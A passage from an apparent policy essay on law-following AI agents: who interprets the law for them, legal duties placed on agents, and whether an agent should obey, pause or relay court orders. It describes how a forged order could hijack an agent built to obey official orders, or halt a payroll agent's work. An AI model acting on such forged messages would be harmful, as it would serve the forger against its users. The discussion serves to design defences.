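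Agents that always obeyed judges would create the opposite danger. O'Keefe and his co-authors worry that a single trial judge could change how every law-following agent in the country interprets the law, which would magnify that judge's mistakes. They suggest giving disputes over how agents should interpret the law to a panel of trial judges chosen at random from around the country. This seems sensible, though a panel would take longer than a single judge to stop an agent that was doing harm.

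Workshop participants also disagreed about what it would mean to place legal duties on the agent itself. Some feared this would distract attention from the developer. Others thought an agent with duties would need some rights, such as a right to appeal, before a court could judge it fairly. Hernandez Delgado points out that Spain already fines investment funds that are not legal persons, and suggests that agents could have money set aside to pay their fines. That could help a victim get paid, but the court would still need a human to receive its papers.

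### Obeying, pausing or passing it on

Following the law in general does not require an agent to obey every document that looks like a court order. An agent can do any of the following without doing the others:

| Task | Example | What the agent has to judge | What a forger could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the general law | Refuse to sell counterfeit bags | What the law requires | Little, unless the agent believes a false report |
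| Obey a particular order | Stop all sales because a judge says so | Whether the order is genuine and applies to its user | Control over what the agent does |
| Relay an order | Send the order to the user's phone | Whether a message might be an order | The user's attention |

Direct obedience is the riskiest option, because a fake order can hijack an agent built to obey official ones. Signatures would help, as they would for robotaxis, but there are far more courts and agencies than dispatch centres, and a register covering all of them in every country would take many years to build. Until one exists, agents should probably relay most orders to a human.

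An agent can also pause while it waits for an answer. O'Keefe and his co-authors think agents should consult human lawyers in some cases, but that doing so for every legal question would make agents much less efficient. Answers would also be slow to arrive at night, when agents do much of their unsupervised work. The agent should therefore pause only the activity that the order concerns. If an agent that handles a company's payroll stopped all its work to check a doubtful email about one supplier, a forger could keep the whole staff from being paid.

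The agent that was selling handbags at two in the morning could have responded to the London order by stopping its emails about those bags, carrying on with its other work, and ringing its user's phone until somebody answered. It would not have paid anyone or revealed any data because of the email. If the order was fake, the user would have lost a few hours of sales. If it was genuine, the emails would have stopped five hours earlier, and the user would have had actual notice of the order on waking.

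The user then has to decide whether the order is real, and people are not very good at this. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) reports nearly 61,000 complaints about such scams between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses of more than $1.6 billion. In 6,833 of them, the scammer used a story such as missed jury duty or a missed court date. An agent could help by finding the court's telephone number on its website and showing it next to the message, with a warning not to use any number in the message.

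These safeguards don't work if the user doesn't want to know about an order. Someone who knowingly sells counterfeits can tell the agent to delete anything from a court, or choose an agent without the safeguards. The brand's owner would then have to turn to the email service or the payment company, which would first have to check that the order was genuine.
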